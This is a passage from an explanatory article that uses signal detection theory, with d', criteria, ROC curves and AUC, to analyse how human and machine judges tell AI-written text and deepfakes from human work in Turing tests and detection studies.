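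If the judge expects equal numbers of people and machines but thinks mistaking a person for a machine is four times as bad as mistaking a machine for a person, the best criterion for a d' of 1 is again −1.39 and the machine again passes 81% of the time. Researchers therefore can't tell from c alone whether a judge expects few machines or is reluctant to call a person a machine. For Turing's embarrassed jurors, mistaking a machine for a person is the worse error, so they would answer "machine" too often even if they estimated the share of machines correctly.

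Expectations and the relative harm of each error can also push verdicts in the same direction. If a teacher thinks that 20% of essays come from AI and that a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case, the teacher should let 99.9% of the AI essays pass with a d' of 1, and still 39% with a d' of 3.

Users of detection software face the same choice, because a detector gives each text a score and someone must decide which scores count as AI. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, describes a study in which Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas first tested detectors at the threshold with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. They then varied the threshold to show how policymakers could set it according to their tolerance for each error. In the basic model, the largest gap is always at c = 0, which is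 the best threshold only if the two kinds of text are equally common and the two errors equally bad, or if differences in frequency and harm cancel out.

Most Turing tests don't meaningfully penalize either error. Jones and Bergen suggest offering incentives in future tests to see whether people discriminate better when more is at stake. A flat bonus for every correct verdict penalizes both errors equally, so it should not change the best criterion, and any change in d' would then reflect effort. A bonus only for catching machines would mostly make judges more suspicious.

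### Rare deepfakes

To test whether people adjust their criterion, an experiment has to change the share of fakes and nothing else. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) did this with video in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*. Prolific workers watched silent 12-second clips of faces, one at a time, and said whether each was real or a deepfake, a video that software has altered to show a false face. Half the clips were fake in the standard condition, and 20% were fake in another. Participants found out after every clip whether they had been right, so they could learn the share of fakes.

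Other participants did the same kind of task with fakes that were much easier to spot. A computer vision model had exaggerated the flaws in these videos, which made the faces ripple and warp. Josephs and colleagues count "fake" as the positive answer, so the table below reverses their rates and the sign of c to make "real" the positive answer.

| Fakes | Share of clips that were fake | Real clips judged real | Fake clips judged real | d' | c |
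|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 72% | 27% | 1.29 | +0.01 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 84% | 45% | 1.19 | −0.48 |
| Exaggerated | 50% | 97% | 5% | 3.75 | −0.13 |
| Exaggerated | 20% | 98% | 5% | 3.85 | −0.22 |

When ordinary deepfakes became rare, many more of them passed as real. Sensitivity (d') fell from 1.29 to 1.19, which was not significant, while the criterion shifted by a large amount. The experiment could detect a loss of sensitivity, since d' fell significantly, to 1.04, when participants saw only two seconds of each clip. So rarity seems to have changed how readily people said "real", with little or no effect on how well they could tell deepfakes from real clips.

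The results for the exaggerated fakes support the formula's other prediction. Their d' was about three times as high, and making them rare hardly changed how many passed. At such extreme rates, the estimate of c depends heavily on the correction for rates near 0 and 1, but the raw percentages show the same pattern.

The judges saw faces on video and received feedback, so the effect may not be the same size in a Turing test. No published experiment seems to have varied the true or stated share of AI-written texts for human judges. *Represented but misread* found that when language models acted as judges, a stated share mainly moved their criterion.

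### Do people shift as far as they should?

In the deepfake experiment, participants moved their criterion about 40% of the way to the best one. With 20% fakes and a d' of 1.19, the best criterion is −1.16, and participants moved from +0.01 to −0.48. If they had moved all the way, about 72% of the rare deepfakes would have passed as real, instead of 45%.

This fits many older findings in psychology. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. Some participants read that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers. People usually do better when they learn a base rate through practice. In detection experiments since the 1960s, participants have typically moved the criterion in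 the right direction, but less than the formula requires.

One possible reason is that a full shift improves accuracy only slightly. The participants who saw rare deepfakes were right about 78% of the time, slightly less than the 80% they would have scored by calling everything real. The best criterion would have given them about 83%. Few people would notice a difference of five points over 100 clips, and many probably find it strange to give nearly the same answer every time when they are supposed to tell two things apart. The average may also combine people who shift fully with others who don't shift at all.

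People depart from the formula even more clearly when the evidence is almost useless. In the experiments of *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants read 16 self-presentations, such as dating profiles, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". They knew that people had written some and an AI system others; in fact, half were by each. They chose "likely" or "definitely" human 53.8% of the time. The other 46.2% includes "not sure", so the lean towards "human" was stronger among the ratings that took a side.

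Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, gives the accuracy in six such experiments with AI-written self-presentations as 50 to 52%. At 52%, an unbiased judge has a d' of only 0.1. An ideal judge with that d' who expected just 55% of the profiles to be human would say "human" about 98% of the time. Real participants divided their answers far more evenly. They may all have expected a share very close to half, but it is more likely that people adjust their answers to their expectations less than an ideal judge would.

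So the pass rates in the earlier table are best read as limits. If people generally move about 40% of the way, as they did with the deepfakes, a machine with a d' of 1 would pass 52% of the time if the judge expects 80% of participants to be people, and 15% of the time if the judge expects 20%. That difference is still large enough to decide whether the machine reaches a 50% pass mark.

### What warnings do

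A warning changes expectations without giving the exact share of machines. Ideally it would make people look more closely and so raise d', but it may only make them more suspicious of everything.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five real clips. A second group saw four real clips and a well-made deepfake, without any warning. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. As a test of whether a set contained a fake, these answers give a d' of about zero.

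A third group saw the same clips as the second, but was first warned that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% marked just the deepfake as fake, and 45% marked more than one clip. Lewis and colleagues suggest that warnings may make people suspicious of real videos too.

The comparison can't establish that, because the two groups answered different questions. People with a warning had to say which clips were fake, while people without one had to say whether anything was unusual, so their hit rates and false-alarm rates can't be compared. The words "at least one" also invited participants to mark several clips. The 21.6% figure is better than it sounds, because it requires judging all five clips correctly. Someone with an independent 74% chance of being right about each clip would get all five right about 22% of the time. Among participants who marked a single clip, 39.3% chose the deepfake,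 about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

The groups without a warning offer better evidence about suspicion because they all answered the same question. Among those who saw only real clips, people who already knew about deepfakes were 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd, and younger participants were 21 points more likely to do so than older ones. Neither group's reports rose significantly when the set included a deepfake. People who knew about deepfakes therefore had a stricter criterion but no clear gain in sensitivity, though they may differ from others in many ways.

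Lewis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the accompanying videos, both real and fake. A shift in the criterion produces this pattern, but whether d' also changed depends on the size of the two increases in disbelief. The evidence on images is less clear. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a literature review, reports that preparing people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications. More suspicion alone would make people classify synthetic faces more accurately and real faces less accurately.

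### Readers who don't think of machines at all

Judges in a Turing test know that the witness may be a machine, but readers of ordinary email may not consider the possibility. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine that someone called Alex had sent them a message, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT wrote all the messages. Some participants learned nothing about who wrote the message. Others read that Alex wrote it, that a chatbot did, or that it could be either.

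The participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. On a combined scale with an average near zero, Alex scored 0.39 when participants knew Alex was the author and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used a chatbot. When they had no information, the score was 0.43, practically the same as when they knew Alex was the author. When they were reminded that either was possible, the score was 0.13.

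Zhu and Molnar assume that an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the two known cases, weighted by how likely each seems. The score of 0.13 then implies that readers saw a 19.4% chance that a machine had written the text, and the score of 0.43 implies a chance of about zero. But on average, the participants thought that 31.6% of Americans used chatbots at least weekly to write or edit messages to others. As in the study of lawyers and engineers, people seem not to have fully applied their belief about the base rate to the case in front of them.

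A judge who expects 19.4% machines and uses the best criterion would let a machine with a d' of 1 pass 82% of the time. But this study didn't collect verdicts of "human" or "machine" or include text by real people for comparison, so d' and c can't be calculated from its data. Readers may also have given Alex the benefit of the doubt because they thought it unfair to mark someone down on a mere possibility. If so, the 19.4% would partly reflect how serious they considered that mistake, and would understate how strongly they suspected a machine.

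In a later summary for The Conversation, Molnar reports that participants in two experiments, more than 1,300 people, showed the same lack of suspicion. Even those who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious when they had no information about the author, so using the tools apparently doesn't lead people to expect them in others' messages.

Readers sometimes suspect AI authorship without being prompted. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI (35.1%), the reviewer raised the suspicion that AI had written the book. The share did not exceed 5.7% in any of the other seven categories.

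Readers of books about chatbots may well have AI on their minds and need less evidence to suspect it. But these books were also the most often self-published, and several reviewers independently pointed to concrete signs, such as leftover chatbot responses in the text. Some others used "AI-generated" merely as an insult for shallow writing. Nobody knows how many of the books AI wrote, so hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated, and the data can't show whether reviewers were expecting AI or recognizing it.

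### Why comparing two witnesses removes the problem

Jones and Bergen give the base rate as one reason to prefer the three-party test. In a two-party test, they argue, participants could go wrong by assuming that every witness is human or that every witness is a machine. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human.

The derivation above shows why this works. Let a and b be the strength of the evidence for the left and right witnesses. If the experimenter assigns the sides at random, the odds before the conversation are even. After it, the odds that the left witness is the human are e^(d'·a) / e^(d'·b) = e^(d'·(a − b)), which exceed 1 whenever a is greater than b. These odds don't depend on the share of machines in the world, so a machine with a d' of 1 wins 24% of the time whether the judge believes bots are rare or everywhere.

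It also doesn't matter whether trusting a machine is worse than rejecting a person. A judge who picks the wrong witness does both, so there is only one kind of mistake and no reason to prefer one side.

A forced choice can't show how often a machine would deceive people who encounter it on its own. Zhu and Molnar's readers, for instance, barely considered that a machine might be involved, whereas readers in a forced choice are told that every pair includes one. To predict deception in ordinary email, researchers would need both d' and the criterion that readers use in that setting.

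The other remaining influence is what judges believe machines are like. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. Some interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In the model, beliefs about the number of machines move the criterion, while beliefs about their character change the evidence and therefore d'. Beliefs about character can even make d' negative, as happened with GPT-4.5 and its persona. Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly as people revise their ideas about machines, so the same model could get a different d' from next year's judges, even in a three-party test.

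## What do confidence ratings and ROC curves add?

Researchers can move a judge's criterion by changing what the judge expects, but each change requires another round of testing. Asking judges how sure they are gives researchers several criteria from a single round. A judge who says "definitely human" only on very strong evidence applies a strict criterion to that answer and a more lenient one to "possibly human".

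Many studies of AI-written text already collect confidence ratings. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), for example, untrained readers rated passages as "definitely human-written", "possibly human-written", "possibly machine-generated" or "definitely machine-generated".

### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a reader uses this scale to rate 100 texts by people and 100 by a machine, with these invented results:

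| Rating | Texts by people | Texts by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human | 35 | 7 |
| Possibly human | 31 | 24 |
| Possibly machine | 22 | 38 |
| Definitely machine | 12 | 31 |

We can draw the line between "human" and "machine" in three places. If only "definitely human" counts as "human", the hit rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 7%. If "possibly human" counts too, we add the second row to the first and get rates of 66% and 31%. If everything except "definitely machine" counts, the rates are 88% and 69%.

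The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It starts at (0, 0), where nothing counts as "human", passes through (0.07, 0.35), (0.31, 0.66) and (0.69, 0.88), and ends at (1, 1), where everything does. A reader who cannot tell the texts apart produces points on the diagonal. The better a reader can tell them apart, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

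The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. To calculate it by the trapezoid rule, we join the points with straight lines, cut the area under them into vertical strips, multiply the width of each strip by its average height, and add the results.

| Strip (false-alarm rate) | Width | Average height | Area |
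|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.012 |
| 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.505 | 0.121 |
| 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.770 | 0.293 |
| 0.69 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.940 | 0.291 |

The areas add up to an AUC of 0.717. A smooth curve through the same points would give about 0.73, because the straight lines cut off a little of the area. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, warns that the loss can be substantial when the scale has few response options, and advises comparing areas calculated this way only between conditions with the same number of options.

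Confidence ratings are most useful when a judge gives nearly the same verdict every time. In a pilot study for *Represented but misread*, four commercial language models judged German chat messages under five different prompts. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, so their verdicts looked almost equally bad, but their confidence ratings were very different. Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so it ordered the messages fairly well but had a very lenient criterion. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rate AI messages as more human than the human ones. A leaning towards "human" can't produce an AUC below 0.5, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the messages.

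People who judged the messages in a separate experiment reached an AUC of 0.82. Researchers rarely report an AUC for human readers of text, even when they have the ratings needed to calculate one. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), people chose among the same four levels of certainty, but the main comparison gives an AUC for the software detectors and only percent correct for the people.

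The ratings in that study do show a bias at the confident end of the scale. Half the texts came from a machine, yet over 70% of the "definitely" votes by untrained online workers were for "human". Among university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group, the share was 52.1%. The students were also more accurate on the longest excerpts, at over 70% compared with about 50% for the online workers. The examples may not be the only reason for these differences, since the students and the workers were different groups.

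### The area theorem

The AUC is also the probability of identifying the person's text in a random pair, one text by a person and one by the machine, if you choose the text with the more human rating and toss a coin when the ratings are equal. In the invented example, the 100 texts by people and 100 by the machine form 10,000 possible pairs. The person's text has the more human rating in 6,076 of them, and the ratings are equal in 2,197, so the AUC is (6,076 + 2,197/2)/10,000, or 71.7%.

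This is the area theorem: the AUC of a two-party test equals the proportion correct in a three-party test with the same witnesses and a judge without position bias. It holds whatever the shape of the two evidence curves. If they are normal and equally wide, it leads back to the forced-choice formula, with the AUC in place of the proportion correct:

d' = √2 · z(AUC)

The theorem lets us predict the result of one kind of test from the other. GPT-4's d' of 0.34 in the 2024 test implies an AUC of 0.59, so judges in a three-party test should pick the person about 59% of the time. Jones and Bergen's three-party test did not include GPT-4, but it did include ELIZA. ELIZA's d' of 1.21 predicts 80% correct, and the Prolific workers were correct 73% of the time. With so few games, chance could explain the difference.

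There are also good reasons the prediction might fail. A judge with two witnesses can ask both the same question and notice a contrast that neither answer would reveal alone, which should make the task easier than the theorem predicts. But a judge who has five minutes for two conversations can give each only half as much attention. The two tests also rarely use the same people as witnesses or give the machine the same prompt.

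In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), the same participants judged some texts singly and others in pairs. They were right about 57% of the single texts, with an average d' of 0.40. That d' predicts 61% correct for pairs, but they got 78% right.

But the pairs were social media comments, while the single texts were longer pieces on general or scientific topics. The kind of text clearly matters, since d' was 0.54 for the general texts and only 0.21 for the scientific ones. Even a d' of 0.54 predicts only 65% accuracy on pairs, so either the comments were much easier to judge or the direct comparison helped a lot. Chein and colleagues think both probably contributed. A proper test of the prediction would have people judge the same material both singly and side by side, and they knew of no earlier study that had done this.

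### When one kind of text varies more

Each point on a rating ROC gives its own d'. For the invented reader, the three values are far apart:

| Ratings that count as "human" | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely human | −0.39 | −1.48 | 1.09 | 0.87 |
| Definitely or possibly human | 0.41 | −0.50 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| All except definitely machine | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

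Every row has the same reader and texts. In an ordinary two-party test, we would see only one of these rows, and a lenient reader would seem much less able than a strict one.

This happens because the counts come from a model in which the people's curve is 1.25 times as wide as the machine's. The wider curve extends further to the right, so many people and very few machines exceed a strict criterion. It also extends further to the left, so a fair number of people fall below even a lenient one.

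We can detect unequal widths by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Put the machine's centre at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the people's centre at m with a standard deviation of σ. For a cut-off at x, z(false-alarm rate) is −x and z(hit rate) is (m − x)/σ. Substituting the first into the second gives

z(hit rate) = m/σ + z(false-alarm rate)/σ

This is a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. In general, the slope s is the machine's standard deviation divided by the people's. Swets explains that d' assumes a slope of 1. The invented reader's z(hit rate) rises by 1.56 while z(false-alarm rate) rises by 1.97, so the slope is 0.79, close to the true value of 1/1.25 = 0.80.

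When the slope isn't 1, d_a is a better measure than d'. It divides the distance between the centres by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(hit rate) − s · z(false-alarm rate)]

When the slope is 1, d_a equals d'. In the table, d_a stays between 0.87 and 0.89 while d' falls by more than a third.

There is some evidence that human texts vary more than machine texts. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compares the introductions of 76 linguistics papers with versions by four language models. The human introductions averaged 0.33 for similarity to one another in the order of their argument, while the sets of machine versions averaged 0.37 to 0.46. The more uniform machine texts were also easier to recognise. A reader who had learned about these patterns identified all 30 introductions from a prompt that made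 the model's texts more alike, but only 24 of 30 from a basic prompt.

Length shows a similar difference in *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical abstracts. The standard deviation was 98.5 words for the human abstracts and 32.5 for the machine ones, although the prompt had asked the machines for 230 to 250 words. Such differences widen the people's curve only if readers treat the feature as evidence.

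The machines' curve can be the wider one if researchers pool several models. GPT-4 and ELIZA were 0.87 standard deviations apart in the 2024 test. Pooling them in equal numbers adds 0.19 (the square of half that distance) to the variance and makes the curve 9% wider. Pooling models of similar ability widens the curve much less, and the increase would be under 2% for the three models in the medical study.

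In other fields, unequal widths are common. *Chapter 12 Empirical AUC*, from an online textbook, calls the better fit of the unequal-width model to clinical data "an almost universal finding". *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the method to three language models that answered factual questions. It treated correct answers as the signal, wrong answers as the noise, and the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer as the evidence. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones, and almost twice as much in the most extreme case.

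In the same study, d_a and AUC rank two models differently. Mistral had a higher d_a than Llama-3-Instruct (1.97 compared with 1.39) but a lower AUC (0.713 compared with 0.773). Cacioli concludes from d_a that Mistral discriminated better. If the signal and noise distributions are normal, however, d_a should equal √2 · z(AUC), which gives only 0.80 for Mistral and 1.06 for Llama. Mistral's d_a also changed considerably with the way the confidence scores were grouped, while the AUC was stable. The AUC is therefore the safer guide here, and it favours Llama. The paper also prints the d_a formula with s in front of z(hit rate). That is correct only if s is the signal's standard deviation divided by the noise's, but the paper defines s as the inverse.

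Collecting confidence ratings does not always change the estimate of sensitivity much. Kornbrot reanalysed data from four people who judged whether a line was the shorter or the longer of two possible lengths and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. The full ROC curve gave nearly the same sensitivity as the two-way verdicts alone. But there is little reason for one stimulus to vary more than the other when there are only two lengths, and more reason to expect unequal variation when texts come from many different people.

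### Are confident judges right more often?

A rating ROC treats confidence as a measure of how strong the evidence is. If that assumption is right, confident verdicts should be correct more often than hesitant ones. This seems to hold for photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people judging whether photographs were real or AI-generated were right about 30% of the time at level 2 of a seven-point confidence scale and 82% of the time at level 7.

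For text, the opposite can happen. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages. Each pair contained two continuations of the same text, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o. Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. About half learned after each pair whether they were right.

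Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time (d' = 0.19). Each step up the confidence scale went with 13% lower odds of a correct answer, and at level 7 they did worse than chance. Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (d' = 0.55), and the negative relationship between confidence and accuracy disappeared. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, so feedback did not simply make people more cautious.

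Wrong beliefs about AI writing probably explain much of this. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume the more readable passage was written by a human. Feedback weakened that assumption. Some participants without feedback were consistently wrong, so they had apparently noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it.

These participants compared two passages, so their confidence was about the choice between them. The effect on an ROC curve is easier to see with single texts. Suppose a reader is right about 55 of 100 texts by people and 55 of 100 by a machine, but makes more mistakes when sure:

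| Rating | Texts by people | Texts by the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human | 14 | 18 |
| Possibly human | 41 | 27 |
| Possibly machine | 27 | 41 |
| Definitely machine | 18 | 14 |

The curve now passes through (0.18, 0.14), (0.45, 0.55) and (0.86, 0.82). It is below the diagonal near both ends and above it in the middle, and the AUC is only 0.51. If the same reader were right in 66% of the "definitely" verdicts and 50% of the "possibly" verdicts, overall accuracy would still be 55%, but the AUC would be 0.58.

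On z axes, the three points do not lie on a straight line, so neither d' nor d_a describes this reader well. The middle point gives a d' of 0.25, while the other two each give −0.17. With only "human" or "machine" verdicts, the reader would appear to have a little ability, and it would not be clear that their strongest impressions were misleading.

Confidence doesn't reliably identify the better judges either. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) finds that such people are highly accurate at detecting AI-generated text, while people without that experience perform close to chance. Yet the two groups had similar average confidence ratings, at 4.39 and 4.03. Readers may even be more confident about text from a more advanced model, despite being misled by it more often. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues,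 2025) surveyed 403 Japanese readers. A text by OpenAI's o1 passed as human more often than one by GPT-4o, and readers were also more confident in their verdicts on the o1 text. The survey used only one text per model, so the difference could come from those particular texts.

In the medical study by Hack and colleagues, eight urologists gave 480 verdicts, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right (p = 0.749). From the lowest confidence level to the highest, they were right 67%, 58%, 50%, 50% and 61% of the time, though the first figure is based on only nine verdicts. Machines wrote three quarters of the abstracts, so a bias towards answering "AI" would also raise the percentage correct. These percentages are not enough to draw an ROC curve, which requires separate counts of the human and machine abstracts that received each combination of verdict and confidence.

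## When people cannot tell, is the cause in the text or in the judge?

Moving the criterion leaves d' unchanged, but d' still depends on who is judging. GPT-4's d' of 0.34 in the 2024 two-party test measures how well those interrogators could tell GPT-4 from people. Other interrogators might have noticed more in the same conversations.

A low d' can therefore have two causes. The text may contain almost no signs that a machine wrote it, or it may contain plenty that the judge overlooks or misinterprets. Zhao and colleagues borrow terms from neuroscience and call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Feedback or software may help a judge who misreads the signs, but neither can help if the text contains none.

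### The best possible judge

The ideal observer is an imaginary judge who knows how often people and the machine would produce every possible text, and who uses this knowledge in the best possible way. Suppose that people and a machine only ever answer a question with one of three replies, and that the judge sees equal numbers of both:

| Reply | People | Machine | Ideal observer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
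| "lol yes" | 50% | 10% | Human |
| "Yes" | 40% | 40% | Toss a coin |
| "Certainly!" | 10% | 50% | Machine |

The ideal observer is right 70% of the time. No judge can do better, because a few people write "Certainly!" and the machine sometimes writes "lol yes".

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2, or 0.4. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard result for equal numbers of human and machine texts, which we can write as

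highest possible proportion correct = (1 + TV) / 2

If the ideal observer's evidence follows two equally wide bell curves with a d' of 1, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.38 and the limit on accuracy is 69%, which is also the accuracy of any unbiased judge with that d'.

A similar limit applies to forced choices. TV is also the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that any judge can reach at any criterion, so every ROC curve lies on or below the line where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate plus TV. The area under that line, cut off at a hit rate of 1, is

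highest possible AUC = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

By the area theorem, this is also a limit on the proportion correct when the judge sees one text of each kind. For the three replies, the limit is 82%, but the ideal observer would get 78%.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of all possible texts, so we cannot calculate TV for real writing. But we can use the same formulas to get a lower bound on TV from a judge's accuracy. If some judge gets 80% of single texts right, the texts do differ, and TV must be at least 0.6. If a judge gets only 50% right, TV could still be high, since another judge might do much better. Even many failed judges would only make it more plausible that the texts don't differ.

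The limit also depends on what the judge observes. Schnell notes that more text can't make the best possible detector worse, and may make it better. In a live Turing test, the interrogator can also ask questions that bring out a difference, which isn't possible with a finished essay. Human and machine writing also vary. Schoolchildren write differently from lawyers, and one model writes differently under two prompts. A judge who is very good at telling one group of people from one machine may therefore do badly with a different group and machine.

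### Three kinds of judge, one set of answers

Zhao and colleagues applied this distinction by giving the same texts to people, language models and a simple classifier. The texts came from the Strange Stories test, which asks people to explain why a character in a short story did something, such as lie or speak ironically. They kept only correct answers, so a judge could not identify the machine by looking for mistakes. They paired a person's answer with one from GPT-4 in 119 cases and with one from GPT-5 in 120. Neither model was told to imitate a person.

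Half the judges had to find the human answer, and half had to find the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers. The models gave as many verdicts as the people.

The classifier was a logistic regression on twelve features of the two answers, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. The researchers chose these features from the explanations that people and models gave for their verdicts. The table shows the published d' values, with the values divided by √2 in brackets. For the classifier, the published figure is the percentage of pairs it got right.

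| Judge | Pairs with GPT-4 | Pairs with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People, "find the AI" | 1.36 (0.96) | 0.77 (0.54) |
| People, "find the human" | 1.10 (0.78) | 0.27 (0.19) |
| Language model, "find the AI" | 0.79 (0.56) | 2.09 (1.48) |
| Language model, "find the human" | −1.11 (−0.78) | 2.01 (1.42) |
| Classifier | 98.3% (3.00) | 92.5% (2.04) |

People trying to pick the human answer over GPT-5's did barely better than chance, but the classifier got 92.5% of the same pairs right with only twelve features. GPT-5's writing therefore differs from a person's more than one would conclude from the people's results alone. By the forced-choice formula, TV must be about 0.61 or more, so an ideal observer who saw the answers one at a time would be right at least 81% of the time.

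GPT-5 as a judge probably did about as well as the classifier. Its d' looks clearly lower mainly because the correction for extreme rates pulls down values near the ceiling. Undoing the correction implies that GPT-5 was right in roughly 90% of its verdicts. The same calculation gives people about 77% and 72% against GPT-4, and 65% and 55% against GPT-5.

Both the text and the judges contributed to people's decline. The classifier's d' fell by about a third between the two generations, so the newer answers were closer to human ones. People's d' fell by 43% when they looked for the AI and by 75% when they looked for the human. If their d' had also fallen by a third, it would have been 0.65 and 0.53 on the converted scale, instead of 0.54 and 0.19.

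That split is only approximate. The classifier's 98.3% is so close to perfect that its d' could be anything from 2.4 up. The study also used new human answers for the comparison with GPT-5, and these may have been easier or harder to recognise than the old ones.

### What a negative d' means

When GPT-4 had to find the human answer, its d' was −1.11, so it picked the machine's answer most of the time. A bias towards "human" cannot cause this, because moving the criterion does not change the order of the human and machine curves. Judges can call machines human more often than they call people human only if the machines' curve lies to the right of the people's. The judges must have detected a real difference between the two and taken it as a sign of the wrong source.

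There is one exception in a two-party test. If the people's curve is wider than the machine's, a very lenient judge may call machines human slightly more often than they call people human, even though the people's centre is higher. This can hardly explain the clearer cases. The students who read Turing test transcripts called 84% of the GPT-4o witnesses and 73% of the people human. For the people's centre to be higher with these rates, their curve would have to be more than 1.6 times as wide as GPT-4o's.

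In a forced choice where the machine appears on each side equally often, position bias only brings the result closer to 50%. The 73% win rate of GPT-4.5 with its persona therefore shows that the judges' evidence tended to favor it over the real person, however that evidence was distributed. It also shows that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, because reversing every verdict would have identified the real person in 73% of the games. A perfect imitation would win half the games, so a win rate of 73% is as far from indistinguishable as one of 27%.

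Answer length explains GPT-4's negative d' in the study by Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether the task was to find the AI or the human. Because its own answers were longer than people's, this choice was usually right when the task was to find the AI and usually wrong when it was to find the human.

If a judge is drawn to one of the two texts whatever the question, d' rises in one task and falls by about the same amount in the other, so averaging the two tasks cancels out the effect. GPT-4's average is −0.16 on the published scale, so it had practically no ability to tell the sources apart, and its pull towards the AI's answer was 0.95. For people judging GPT-5's answers, the average is 0.52 and the pull is 0.25, so their d' of 0.27 in the "find the human" task understates how well they could tell the answers apart.

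Interrogators in a Turing test are normally asked only to identify the human. If some of them tend to pick the wittier or friendlier witness, this could favour the machine. The usual design cannot detect this bias, but asking half of the interrogators to identify the machine instead would reveal it.

### Valid cues and used cues

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model is a framework for this kind of error. A judge cannot see the truth directly and has to infer it from cues. Each cue has a validity, which is how well it predicts the truth, and a utilization, which is how strongly and in which direction it affects the verdict. Judges can fail because there are no valid cues, because they ignore the valid ones, or because they use a cue in the wrong direction. Only the last can make d' negative.

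In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman had 4,600 participants judge 7,600 self-presentations from professional, dating and hospitality profiles. They then calculated how each feature of a profile changed the odds that a reader would call it AI-generated and the odds that it actually was.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers said "AI" | Odds that AI had generated it |
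|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word combinations | Higher | Lower |
| First-person words, family topics | Lower | No significant difference |

Readers interpreted nonsense and repetition correctly, but gave repetition much too little weight. They took grammar, long words and rare word combinations as evidence for the wrong answer. These errors roughly cancelled out what they got right, and overall accuracy was 51.7%.

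However, the readers agreed with one another slightly but significantly more often than chance would produce, so they were not just guessing. If judges agree this way while their accuracy is near 50%, they must share some cues that don't work. Measuring agreement is a useful check for any study with several judges per text, because judges who see no difference between the texts would agree only by chance.

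A separate group of 1,300 online workers marked whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without judging who had written it. Labeling a profile AI-generated when at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was correct 58.8% of the time. An unbiased judge with that accuracy would have a d' of 0.44, compared with 0.09 for the people who judged authorship directly. People could evidently see some of the valid cues when asked about them, so the failure was partly in how they used those cues to judge authorship. But 58.8% is still low, and these short profiles may have contained little more evidence of who wrote them.

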